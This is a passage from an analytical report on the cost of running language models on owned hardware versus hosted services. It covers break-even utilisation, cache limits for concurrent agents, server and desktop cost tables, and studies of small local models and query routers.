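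Adding agents beyond the memory limit can reduce the total output. Yuan and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.6-27B on the two H100s.

| Task set | Agents at once | Input tokens found in the cache | Output tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 15 | 99% | 30 |
| Terminal tasks | 20 | 17% | 17 |
| Terminal tasks | 25 | 19% | 10 |
| Data analysis | 5 | 99% | 34 |
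| Data analysis | 10 | 25% | 22 |
| Data analysis | 15 | 27% | 15 |

If all the agents were generating at once, going from 15 to 25 agents on the terminal tasks would have cut total output from about 450 tokens a second to 260. On the data analysis tasks, ten agents would have produced about 30% more than five, but 15 would have produced no more than ten. The agents kept pushing one another's caches out of memory, so the server had to repeat prefill. With the caches intact, decode took at least 91% of the model's time.

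Tiwari and colleagues found a similar limit on two H200 GPUs with 282 gigabytes of memory in total. With an older 32-billion-parameter model, the server ran short of cache memory when it had more than ten concurrent sessions. They then changed the server software to favour requests whose caches were still in memory, and to predict from each tool call which session would need its cache soonest. Under heavy load, sessions then finished 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast. A desktop owner can get some of the same benefit by limiting how many agents run at once and queueing the other tasks.

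One agent may also send several requests at once, for example by handing parts of a task to sub-agents. *SiliconBench* gives a figure of 4 to 16 simultaneous requests but does not measure how often agents send them. In TraceLab, each model call led to only 1.2 tool calls on average, which suggests that most agents still do one thing at a time.

Parallel requests help only if the software can batch them. *SiliconBench* tested nine server programs with a very small model on a Mac with an M5 Pro chip. Only one, vllm-metal, more than doubled its throughput on both chat and agent prompts when the number of parallel requests rose from one to 16. Its throughput on the agent prompts was 2.7 times as high. Some programs pad every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest, which can slow processing. On an older Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, one of these programs took 2.5 times as long to process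 prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens together as it did to process them one after another. Padding made up 61% of that batch. The same batch caused almost no slowdown on a Mac with 64 gigabytes.

### Two mini PCs that run day and night

In Tom's Hardware's *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker describes a home system that works without supervision. It collects news stories and grades them by how well they match Stokel-Walker's interests. AI "reporters" then research the best stories and discuss the resulting ideas with AI "editors". The system processes 20 to 50 million tokens a day. It first ran on an AMD mini PC, which had 96 gigabytes of memory and cost about $2,000 in March 2026.

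The machine runs 24 hours a day, so its duty cycle must be close to 100%. Stokel-Walker reports that it processes prompts at about 300 tokens a second and generates only 5 to 10 a second. This would frustrate someone waiting for a reply, but it hardly matters for ideas that can arrive at any time of day. An agent with a 119,000-token conversation would be much less practical on this machine, because rebuilding a lost cache would take more than six minutes.

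At 300 tokens a second, a machine that did nothing but read could process about 26 million tokens a day. Higher daily totals probably mean either that cached tokens are included or that the reported speed is for one of several processes running at once. Several reporters and editors work in parallel, but they are spread over three models with 9 billion parameters each, which keeps any batches small. Small batches may matter less here than for a coding agent, because the prompts have 7,000 to 18,000 tokens and much of the work is therefore prefill, which gains little from batching.

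Stokel-Walker later bought a second mini PC with 128 gigabytes, partly to run larger models, and daily use rose to between 50 and 80 million tokens. Stokel-Walker also tried to run a coding agent on it, with less success. One model felt like too large a drop in quality, and others got stuck in their own reasoning or used up much of their context. Stokel-Walker still pays for subscriptions to hosted models, mainly for coding, but now runs at least two-thirds of all tokens locally.

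Stokel-Walker estimates that the first machine saved about $1,500 in two months compared with buying the same number of tokens from GPT-5.4-mini. At 20 to 50 million tokens a day, that is a saving of $0.50 to $1.25 per million. The estimate shows that a busy local machine can replace a large bill, but it compares a small open-weight model with a closed commercial one. Hosts could probably sell tokens from the same 9-billion-parameter models for much less.

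Work that can wait for a slow mini PC also qualifies for the discounts that some providers give on delayed jobs. Doubleword's 24-hour price for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.66 per million new input tokens, is near the bottom of the range implied by Stokel-Walker's estimate, although V4 Pro has almost 180 times as many parameters as the model in that estimate. The discounted price is therefore the relevant comparison for anyone planning to keep a local machine busy overnight.

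## At what level of use owning a machine pays

Owning a machine and using a shared service cost the same per token when the owner's cost, A/(uQ) + e, equals the hosted price p. Solving for u gives the break-even utilisation:

u* = A/(Q(p − e))

As before, A is the machine's fixed yearly cost, Q its yearly output at full load and e the electricity cost of one more token. Owning is cheaper than the shared service only above u*.

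Owning does not pay at any level of use if p is less than e, because the electricity for each token then costs more than the hosted token. It also never pays if u* is greater than 1, because the machine cannot produce enough tokens to cover its fixed cost even at full load all year.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example of a u* above 1, using a single GPU that costs about $2,200 a month. To match a hosted price of 60 cents per million tokens, the GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month, and to match 15 cents it would need to produce 14.9 billion. Its measured throughput at full load is about 411 million tokens a month, so u* is between 9 and 36. That throughput is only about 156 tokens a second, which is low for a chip that costs $3 an hour. Larger batches would probably lower u* considerably.

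### One model on a desktop machine

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suits a full calculation because it fits on one DGX Spark and many companies host it. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* lists 20 providers. The most-used offer costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. Slightly more than half of the model's tokens are served at about this price or less, so it is a reasonable typical price. The model came out in August 2025 and is starting to disappear from price lists. Doubleword shut down its version on 30 October 2026, according to its *GPT OSS 120B* page.

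The calculation uses the requests from Bhimani and colleagues' benchmark, which averaged 2,670 input tokens and 256 output tokens. At the most-used offer's prices, a request of that size costs about 0.02 cents, or 6.7 cents per million tokens if input and output tokens count equally.

Owning a $6,995 Spark costs $1,513 a year over five years, assuming 8% interest and resale at 20% of the price. The GPU drew 67 watts at full load, so the whole machine probably draws about 100. If it draws 35 watts when idle, like the AMD mini PC in the electricity section, idle power adds $48 a year at 15.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, bringing A to $1,561.

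At its peak of 186 output tokens a second, the Spark also processes about 1,940 input tokens a second. Q is therefore about 67 billion tokens a year, and the extra electricity costs only about 0.1 cents per million. This gives

u* = 1,561/(67,043 × (0.0675 − 0.0013)) = 35%

with Q in millions of tokens and prices in dollars per million.

For a single request, the Spark takes 28 milliseconds per output token, so 256 tokens take about 7.1 seconds. Prefill adds up to 1.4 seconds, assuming the machine processes one prompt at the rate it sustains under full load. Including prefill, the user gets about 30 output tokens a second, or 16% of peak throughput. Other software gives similar speeds. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* reports 41 tokens a second for decode alone, and *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (Zhou, 2025) reports about 50. Even at 50, the user would get about 39 once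 prefill is included.

| Use of the Spark | Utilisation | Tokens per year | Owner's cost per million tokens | Hosted bill for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, half an hour a day | 0.3% | 225 million | $6.94 | $15 a year |
| One request at a time, day and night | 16% | 10.8 billion | $0.15 | $731 a year |
| Full batch, day and night | 100% | 67 billion | $0.025 | $4,525 a year |

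The user in the top row makes about 200 requests a day, which is a lot for one person, and could buy a year of them from a hosted service for $15. Someone who runs requests on their own machine one after another, without a break, still pays more than twice the hosted price. Owning the machine breaks even at about 65 million tokens a day, or 22,000 of these requests.

The Spark can reach 35% utilisation only by handling several requests at once, which slows each of them. While meeting the interactive standard in the Delaware benchmark, the Spark produced at most about 45% of its peak output. To reach 35% at that standard, an owner would have to run the machine at nearly four-fifths of its interactive maximum, day and night. Office hours make up only 22% of the month, so a machine used only then cannot break even at this price.

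### How far the assumptions move the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Electricity at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour | 38% |
| Sold after three years for 40% of the price | 43% |
| Worthless after three years | 62% |
| Dell's version of the machine, at $5,995 | 30% |
| NVIDIA's February price of $4,699 | 24% |
| Hosted price of $0.03 for input and $0.15 for output | 59% |
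| Hosted price of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output | 12% |
| Hosted price of $0.35 for input and $0.75 for output | 6% |

Electricity costs hardly affect the break-even point, even at German prices. The choice of host affects it most: the same model on the same machine can break even at anywhere from 6% to 59% utilisation, depending on the host.

Higher-priced hosts are often faster. One of the two offers at $0.35 runs at 822 tokens a second, which no desktop machine can match. The offers at $0.03 run at between 11 and 51 tokens a second, so they are the closest substitute for a Spark. To break even against the cheapest of them, a Spark would need 59% utilisation, but it can reach only 45% at interactive speed.

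These figures are also based on hosted prices staying the same for five years. If prices fell by 30% a year, the break-even level of use against the most-used offer would rise from 35% to about 60%.

Agents with long conversations change the result in the owner's favour, because most hosts of gpt-oss-120b give little or no discount for cached input. The median model call in TraceLab has 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 tokens of output. The most-used offer would charge 0.6 cents for it, nearly all for cached tokens, and the cheapest offer for this kind of call would charge 0.16 cents. The Spark could process the call in about ten seconds if the cache is still in memory. Owning then pays from about 700 calls a day (roughly two hours of machine time) against the most-used offer, and from about 2,800 (roughly eight hours) against the cheapest.

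TraceLab's developers averaged about 35 calls a day, so one of them would fall far short of both thresholds. An unattended agent running day and night could pass both, even handling one request at a time. The saving would shrink if hosts of this model began to discount cached input as heavily as DeepSeek does.

### A server shared by an organisation

An organisation can buy faster hardware and pool its employees' requests, but it also has to pay people to run the server. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026) gives prices and running costs for servers with eight GPUs. SemiAnalysis measured gpt-oss-120b, with each user receiving 86 tokens a second, at 37,093 tokens a second per B200 chip and 6,958 per chip on the older H200.

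The table assumes eight input tokens for every output token, five years of use, 20% resale value and interest at 8%. It also includes ten hours of staff time a week at $100 an hour.

| | Eight B200s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $550,475 | $397,802 |
| Purchase price per year | $119,000 | $86,000 |
| Maintenance, power and housing per year | $112,000 | $86,000 |
| Staff per year | $52,000 | $52,000 |
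| Total per year | $284,000 | $224,000 |
| Capacity per year | 9.4 trillion tokens | 1.8 trillion tokens |
| Break-even at $0.03 / $0.15 | 70% | Never |
| Break-even at $0.05 / $0.25 | 42% | Never |
| Break-even at $0.15 / $0.60 | 15% | 64% |

The H200 server costs 28% less to buy but has less than a fifth of the capacity for this model. Buying one to replace the typical hosted service would lose money even at full load. A company that already owns one could still find it worth running, because it has already paid the purchase price.

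The B200 server breaks even at 42% utilisation, well above the 15% average estimated earlier for an office server with 430 users. To break even, it would have to process nearly 11 billion tokens a day. If TraceLab's developers are typical, nearly 3,000 developers would run up a hosted bill of $284,000 a year at the most-used offer's prices, including charges for cached input. Few organisations have that many developers, and those with less demand would do better to compare the hosted service with a smaller server.

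Break-even would fall slightly, to 35%, if the service slowed to 50 tokens a second per user, because each B200 would then reach 44,489 tokens a second in total, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings*. The Next Web reports a price increase of more than 15% for early 2027. A 15% rise in both the purchase price and the maintenance fee would raise break-even from 42% to 46%.

Spare capacity could cost much more. If the organisation buys a second B200 server in case the first one fails, the total rises to about $515,000 a year. The first server would then have to run at 76% utilisation to match the most-used offer, and could never match the cheapest one. Sending requests to a host during failures makes more sense. At the 99.46% reliability mentioned earlier, the server would be down for about 47 hours a year, and a host would charge roughly $1,500 for the missed work. An organisation that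 bought the server to keep its data from outside hosts doesn't have this option.

### The 2025 estimate that small models pay back within months

Several published studies reach much more favourable results for owners. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, by Pan and three colleagues, calculates how many months it takes for savings on hosted tokens to cover the price of the GPUs:

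t* = hardware cost / (monthly API bill − monthly electricity cost)

The API bill is what a commercial provider would charge for all the tokens the local machine could produce in a month of office hours. One-third of the tokens are input and two-thirds are output. The table shows the paper's break-even times for three open-weight models against two closed ones.

| Local model | Hardware | Throughput | Against Claude Opus 4 | Against GPT-5 |
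|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | One RTX 5090, $2,000 | 180 tokens/s | 0.3 months | 2.5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two A100s, $30,000 | 220 tokens/s | 3.9 months | 30.9 months |
| Kimi K2 | Sixteen A100s, $240,000 | 800 tokens/s | 8.7 months | 69.3 months |

Pan and colleagues conclude that small models usually break even within three months, medium ones within 6 to 24 months, and large ones often after more than two years. They included only open-weight models that scored within 20% of the best commercial models on benchmarks, which gives some basis for treating them as substitutes. But a company willing to use gpt-oss-120b could also pay a host to run it, instead of buying GPUs or paying for GPT-5.

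That choice reverses the result. With the paper's mix of input and output, GPT-5 costs $7.08 per million tokens, while the most-used offer for gpt-oss-120b now costs 18 cents. At that price, the local machine's monthly output of 139 million tokens would cost about $26 from a host. Electricity for the two A100s costs about $21, which leaves a saving of less than $5 a month on a $30,000 purchase. The machine would take more than 500 years to break even, instead of 31 months. The cheapest host charges less for the tokens than the local machine's electricity costs, so at that price the purchase never pays for itself.

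The long break-even time is partly due to the paper's throughput of 220 tokens a second, which is probably far below what two A100s can do with a large batch. With ten times the throughput at the same power, breaking even against the most-used offer would still take about 11 years.

The assumed volume also favours ownership. For small businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, Pan and colleagues recommend models such as EXAONE 4.0 32B on an RTX 5090, and give a break-even time of 0.3 to 3 months. But they assume the machine replaces about 127 million hosted tokens a month. At 10 million, break-even against GPT-5 would take about 29 months instead of 2.3. The card's price has also more than doubled since their analysis.

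### A server vendor's comparison with cloud rent

Lenovo, which sells the servers it analyses, compares buying a server mainly with renting one from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It claims in the paper's summary that heavily used machines break even in under four months, but at the on-demand rents it lists, none of the six servers would do so even if running costs were zero. The claim may be left over from a version before the July update.

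In the main example, a $397,802 server with eight H200s breaks even after 5.2 months against Microsoft's on-demand price of $114.65 an hour, and after 14.8 months against a five-year reservation at $46.56 an hour. Both figures are for a machine that is running, or rented, 24 hours a day. A company with such steady demand is unlikely to pay the on-demand price for years, so 14.8 months is the more relevant figure.

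The large clouds' list prices are also higher than those in the rest of the market. Amazon's on-demand price for a B200 server works out at $14.28 per chip-hour, compared with Kim's earlier figures of about $6 on demand and up to $3.25 on a multi-year contract. The next table applies these prices to Lenovo's B200 server, using Lenovo's figures for purchase price and running costs.

| Rent per B200 per hour | Break-even if the server runs nonstop | Daily use needed to break even over five years |
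|---|---|---|
| $14.28 | 7 months | 5.3 hours |
| $6.00 | 21 months | 12.7 hours |
| $3.25 | 57 months | 23.5 hours |

At the lowest rent, buying a server costs only slightly less than renting one over its five-year life, before counting interest or staff. A customer who can get that contract loses very little by renting and doesn't have to repair or resell a server.

None of this shows whether the server produces cheaper tokens than a shared service. Lenovo makes that comparison separately and finds that DeepSeek R1 costs 13 cents per million output tokens on a server with eight B300s, compared with $2.19 from an API. But Lenovo assumes the server produces 70,000 tokens a second without interruption for five years, or about 6 billion tokens a day. The paper's customer example suggests that would be hard to reach. Onetera, a company that makes software for local governments, ran a 40-day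 pilot on an eight-GPU server, and one GPU handled all the traffic. The paper presents the other seven as room for growth. If a B300 server were equally underused, a million tokens would cost at least $1.09, and the advantage over the API would shrink from about 17-fold to twofold.

### What individual owners found

Individuals who have published their own accounts tend to compare the same model on owned and hosted hardware, and their results are less favourable to ownership. In January 2026, Joshua8 AI tested gpt-oss-120b on an RTX Pro 6000 workstation card that cost about $8,500. Hosted access to the model then cost 51 cents per million tokens, for a mix of 20% input and 80% output.

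| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Local cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | $0.62 |
| 4 | 505 | $0.21 |
| 64 | 515 | $0.21 |

These costs spread the card's price over three years of continuous use. The host was cheaper for one request at a time, but the card was cheaper for four at once. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one request at a time cost $1.66 per million tokens on the card and $0.058 from a host, a 29-fold difference. This is close to Goedecke's estimate of thirty, although his figure is for electricity and this one is mostly for hardware.

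Joshua8 AI calculates that the card would break even after 28 billion tokens, or about five years at eight hours a day. This is too pessimistic, because the 21 cents already include the card's price, which the calculation then subtracts again. With electricity as the only running cost, at about 4 cents per million tokens, the card would break even after 18 billion tokens, or 3.4 years.

Since then, hosted inference has become cheaper and the card more expensive. The most-used hosted offer now costs 21 cents for the same mix of tokens. At that rate, the owner would break even after about nine years if the card still sold at its old price, and after more than 17 years at its current price of $16,000.

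The hobbyist with the old four-GPU server and the mini PC reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B. If the machines were never idle and their purchase price were spread over two years, a million tokens would cost about $1.28 on the server and 90 cents on the mini PC. Hosts charged 5 to 20 cents for models of that size. The hobbyist kept both machines anyway, mainly to turn blog posts into audio, because the hosted alternative costs several dollars per post.

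### Why the published answers differ so much

Changing the assumptions for a single machine can produce almost the whole range of published results. The next table shows how long the $6,995 Spark takes to pay for itself running gpt-oss-120b as the assumptions become less favourable. The figures exclude interest and resale value.

| What the Spark replaces | How the owner uses it | Time to break even |
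|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at $1.25 / $10 | Full batch, day and night | 19 days |
| Hosted gpt-oss-120b at $0.05 / $0.25 | Full batch, day and night | 19 months |
| Hosted gpt-oss-120b at $0.05 / $0.25 | One request at a time, day and night | 11 years |
| Hosted gpt-oss-120b at $0.05 / $0.25 | One request at a time, 160 hours a month | 71 years |
| The same, with one hour of upkeep a month at $100 | One request at a time, 160 hours a month | Never |

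Changing only the comparison price multiplies the break-even time by about 30. Patil's results also depend on the comparison price. Renting an H100 to run Llama 3.1 8B breaks even with commercial APIs at less than one request a second, but only because the comparison is with much more expensive models. At one request a second, a million output tokens from the rented H100 still cost $7.60. Patil notes that the comparison uses list prices for output. Cheaper input, discounts for cached text and half-price batch services would lower the API bill and raise the traffic needed to break even.

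The assumed volume has a similarly large effect. Knoop and Holtmann base their main break-even times on 30 million tokens a day, which they describe as moderate use by a small team or department. In one comparison, that volume implies that an RTX 5090 breaks even after about 290 days. At 1 million tokens a day, the same purchase takes 8,772 days, or 24 years.

Sharing a server can make owning it pay, even at the same price and with the same hardware. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed one developer, whose monthly bill for Claude was $8,785. A server with four B200s would have cost $10,752 a month if only that developer used it, and $2,560 if others shared it. The shared figure is 24% of the full cost, which is also the ratio of 160 working hours to the 672 hours in four weeks. It therefore seems to be based on other users paying for the server whenever the developer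 is not working.

In the same study, Claude had the larger bill but was cheaper per token, at 57 cents per million tokens compared with $2.83 for the shared server. Judging by the bills, Claude processed about 17 times as many tokens. Ordinary input and output accounted for only $509 of the Claude bill, and most of the rest was presumably for cached text. For a developer comparing two ways to do the same work, the total bill is a better measure than the price per token, provided the results are equally good.

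Published estimates usually make owning look cheaper than it is, because they omit some of the owner's costs. Knoop and Holtmann count only electricity. Spreading the price of the hardware over two years would add 1 to 5 cents per million tokens, which is at least a tenfold increase for their cheapest workloads. Pan and colleagues count the GPUs but not the rest of the server, and leave staff and maintenance to future work. Lenovo includes maintenance, cooling and rack space, and favours the cloud by leaving out its storage and data-transfer fees, but omits interest and the wages of whoever runs the server. For a small machine, wages alone can determine whether owning pays. The Spark saves at most about $365 a month against the most-used host, even with a full batch day and night, so four hours of an engineer's time each month would cost more than the machine saves.

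## When a smaller local model, or control over the machine, changes the answer

A single user usually pays far more than a datacenter does to run the same model. But people with a laptop or desktop often run a smaller model than they would use online, because the larger one doesn't fit on their machine. A smaller model usually needs less computation for each answer, which could make up for the machine's inefficiency if the answers are good enough.

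### How many queries small models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this idea in *Intelligence per Watt* by giving more than 20 local models about a million queries. Roughly half were real messages to ChatGPT and half were reasoning problems, with another 38,500 questions from the academic tests MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. None of the queries had follow-up questions. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters for each token. That includes gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory but not on an ordinary laptop.

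The reasoning problems and tests have known answers. For the chat messages, another language model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a tie counted as a success.

At least one local model succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. To reach this figure, a user would need a chooser that knows in advance which model will get each query right. Having so many models also raises the chance that one succeeds by luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The paper acknowledges this selection effect, which also explains how the local models together beat the best of three closed models on three of the four sets of queries.

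The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3% of queries, up from 23.2% for the best one in 2023. The table compares individual models, and its averages weight each set of queries equally.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
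| gpt-oss-20b | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 51.8% | 58.3% |

gpt-oss-120b did about as well as Gemini in chat but was 13 points behind on reasoning. Qwen3-8B, which is closer to what an ordinary laptop can run, succeeded on only half the chat messages. Local models' success rate on the hardest reasoning problems rose only from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025.

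Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered accuracy by about five points. The loss is often worth accepting because a larger model then fits in the same memory. On SuperGPQA, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits scored 49.0%, slightly more than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which needs about as much memory.

The results provide little evidence about agents. In the study's original announcement, Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote that local models trail the best models by up to 45 percentage points on work such as tool use, long-term planning and long documents. The latest version of the paper adds 245 agent tasks, but mainly to compare a Mac with a server running the same models. Even on the server, the best model completed only 40% of the terminal tasks and 16% of the general assistant tasks.

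### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

The study's main measure, intelligence per watt, is a model's average accuracy divided by the chip's average power while the model answers. The best pairing of local model and chip improved 5.3-fold on this measure between 2023 and 2025, as accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7.

Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B achieved seven times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max chip, but it took 37 seconds per answer instead of 3.5. Its accuracy per joule was only twice as high. The user pays for energy, so accuracy per joule is the better guide to cost.

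The announcement reported that the same model scored 1.5 times as high per watt on a B200 as on an M4 Max. The latest version reduces this to 1.4 times, and puts the gap per joule at 1.6 to 2.3 times. Some of the figures look doubtful. Dividing each model's accuracy by its per-watt score gives a power draw of about 353 watts for the M4 Max, whatever the model, but another study estimated 140 watts for a whole Mac Studio. The scores also imply that the M4 Max took only 1.6 times as long as the B200 to answer with Qwen3-8B, although the B200 reads its memory nearly 15 times as fast. Correcting the power would favour the Mac, whereas correcting the time would favour the B200.

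Both machines also handled one request at a time, which leaves out the datacenter's main advantage of serving many requests at once. In a supplementary test with 64 simultaneous requests, the B200's accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. The table gives the energy per answer, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model and machine | Accuracy | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max, one request | 71% | 16,900 J |
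| Qwen3-8B on an M4 Max, one request | 58% | 15,100 J |
| Qwen3-8B on a B200, 64 requests | 58% | 550 J |
| gpt-oss-120b on a B200, 64 requests | 71% | 540 J |

For the same model, the Mac used about 30 times as much energy as the B200, close to Goedecke's rough estimate. Switching from gpt-oss-120b to the smaller Qwen3-8B on the Mac reduced energy use by only about 10%, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model and does little computation per token for its size.

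### Savings from model size are not savings from location

The paper's most favourable figures for local inference come from a simulation of 80.2 million queries over a day. An ideal router sent each query to one of four small models on an M4 Max if one of them could answer it, and otherwise to Qwen3-235B on an H200 serving 16 requests at once. The local models handled 80.7% of the queries. Compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B, this routing cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%.

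Saad-Falcon and colleagues state that the savings come mainly from using smaller models, not from more efficient hardware. Goedecke points out that a datacenter can run those smaller models too, and advises people who want to save resources to use a small hosted model such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

The simulation's cost estimate supports Goedecke's argument. It uses OpenRouter's prices for hosted models on both sides of the comparison, with Qwen3-4B listed as free. The 74% saving is therefore what a customer would save by switching to smaller hosted models, and it doesn't account for the price of a Mac or its electricity.

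The energy estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other measurements. If moving 80.7% of queries to local machines saves 80.4% of the energy, the local answers must use almost no energy, unless those queries used much more than the others before they were moved. But an M4 Max running Qwen3-8B used about 15,000 joules per answer.

A better argument for moving work to personal devices is that people already own them. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues accept that datacenter chips are more efficient for the same model. But they argue that slow grid connections limit new datacenters in the United States, while 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips sit idle most of the day. They estimate that using these devices would add 30% to 40% to the country's inference capacity. The extra capacity could help during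 a shortage even if each answer took more energy. However, most of these machines have too little memory for the local model that did best in the Stanford tests.

### How a router chooses, and what its mistakes cost

A real router has to choose a model before the answers can be checked. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the router scores each query by how much it needs the large model. Queries that score above a threshold go to the datacenter and the rest stay on the device. Raising the threshold saves money but leaves more hard queries to the small model.

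If the router sends an easy query to the datacenter, the query uses a larger model than it needs. If it keeps a hard query on the device, the user gets a worse answer and may not notice. The Stanford simulation includes only the first kind of error. Every misrouted query in it goes to the large model, so a router with 80% accuracy achieves 80% of the ideal savings. If about 80 of every 100 queries were easy and a router were right 80% of the time on both easy and hard ones, about 16 would go to the datacenter unnecessarily and about four would get a poor local answer.

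Sending a hard query to the larger model doesn't always help either. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) paired a local Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B in the cloud. The small model failed on 49.1% of queries. The large model could fix only some of these failures, amounting to 29.9% of all queries, so even a router that predicted every local failure perfectly would waste about 39% of its cloud calls.

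Training a router on mostly easy queries can make it useless. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79% of the queries in one test set, and the routers learned to choose it almost every time. Their accuracy was 8 points lower than an ideal router's on everyday instructions and 44 points lower on medical exam questions.

Better-designed routers also fall well short of the ideal. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods and found that many reached about the same accuracy, far below an ideal chooser's. More training data and a larger encoder, the component that reads the query, added only 1.24 points on average. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) puts the best routers a few points above the best single model and about 20 points below the ideal chooser. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models, found that several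 recent methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial routers in 14 settings with a random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in a proportion that matched each router's average cost. No router did better than the random choice, and one scored more than 10 points lower. There was little to gain from routing because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less.

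The team also replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run at home. Sending the hardest queries to Opus 5 then did worse than sending randomly chosen queries for the same money, even with perfect knowledge of which queries were hard. Hard queries tend to have long, expensive answers, and Opus 5 often gets them wrong too. Spending the money on moderately difficult queries would have corrected more answers.

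*The Routing Plateau* suggests that routers might do better if a model attempted the query first. This suits a local machine, which usually has spare capacity, so a failed attempt mainly wastes time. The router would still need a reliable way to recognise a bad answer.

Routing is harder still for agents, because a model can't use another model's KV cache. Suppose an agent on a local machine reaches 119,000 tokens of context and then switches to DeepSeek V4 Pro. At peak rates, those tokens cost about 16 cents as new input, compared with half a cent if the service had already cached them. So it is usually better to choose one model for a whole task than to choose again for each call.

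### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. By this measure, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

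Neither model fits on a single personal machine. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each, more than the largest Mac Studio can hold. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion and would need about 1,400 GB. Most people who want to use them will therefore use a hosted service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for the new model as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

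Models for personal machines are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September, the best open-weight model that could run on one server was 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best one for a single GPU was 23 points below. For scale, Willison reports that Opus 5.5, the leader in October, was only five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

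### Will people settle for a weaker model?

Goedecke expects these gaps to keep most people using datacenter models, however good small models become. A laptop might run something as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol within a year, but by then users will expect more and find it frustrating, just as hardly anyone still wants to use GPT-4, which once seemed remarkable. Goedecke also doubts that a 30-billion-parameter model will ever be good enough for everything, since even models that do frontier mathematics are worse than Goedecke at restructuring large codebases.

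The opposing view is that many tasks benefit little from a stronger model once a model can do them well. The ability to prove theorems, for example, does little to improve a routine email. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that 77% of requests to ChatGPT are for practical guidance, information or writing, and argue that these don't need the strongest models. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, concludes that local models with a router can handle the great majority of work. But Tunguz, an investor, relies on the 89% success rate and the 80% energy saving, both of which require a router that always chooses the right model.

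Some people choose cheaper models, while others pay for the strongest. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, so many developers accept a weaker model when it is cheaper. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they use a service built for comparing models and prices. The newsletter Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a task. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), it predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automated work. The journalist with the two mini PCs runs most tokens locally but still pays for hosted models to write code.

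Even if people accept a less capable model, they can use a hosted one, as OpenRouter's customers do. A good enough model makes local inference possible, but running it locally still needs another justification, such as very heavy use, hardware the user already has, or a reason other than cost.

### Privacy and legal duties

With a shared service, the provider receives every prompt. Renting a dedicated GPU keeps other customers off the chip and lets the renter control the software and choose the country, but the datacenter operator still physically controls the machine. If a rule only requires data to stay in one country or off shared machines, a suitable rental is enough. An organisation needs its own machine if a law, contract or client forbids outside companies from holding the data.

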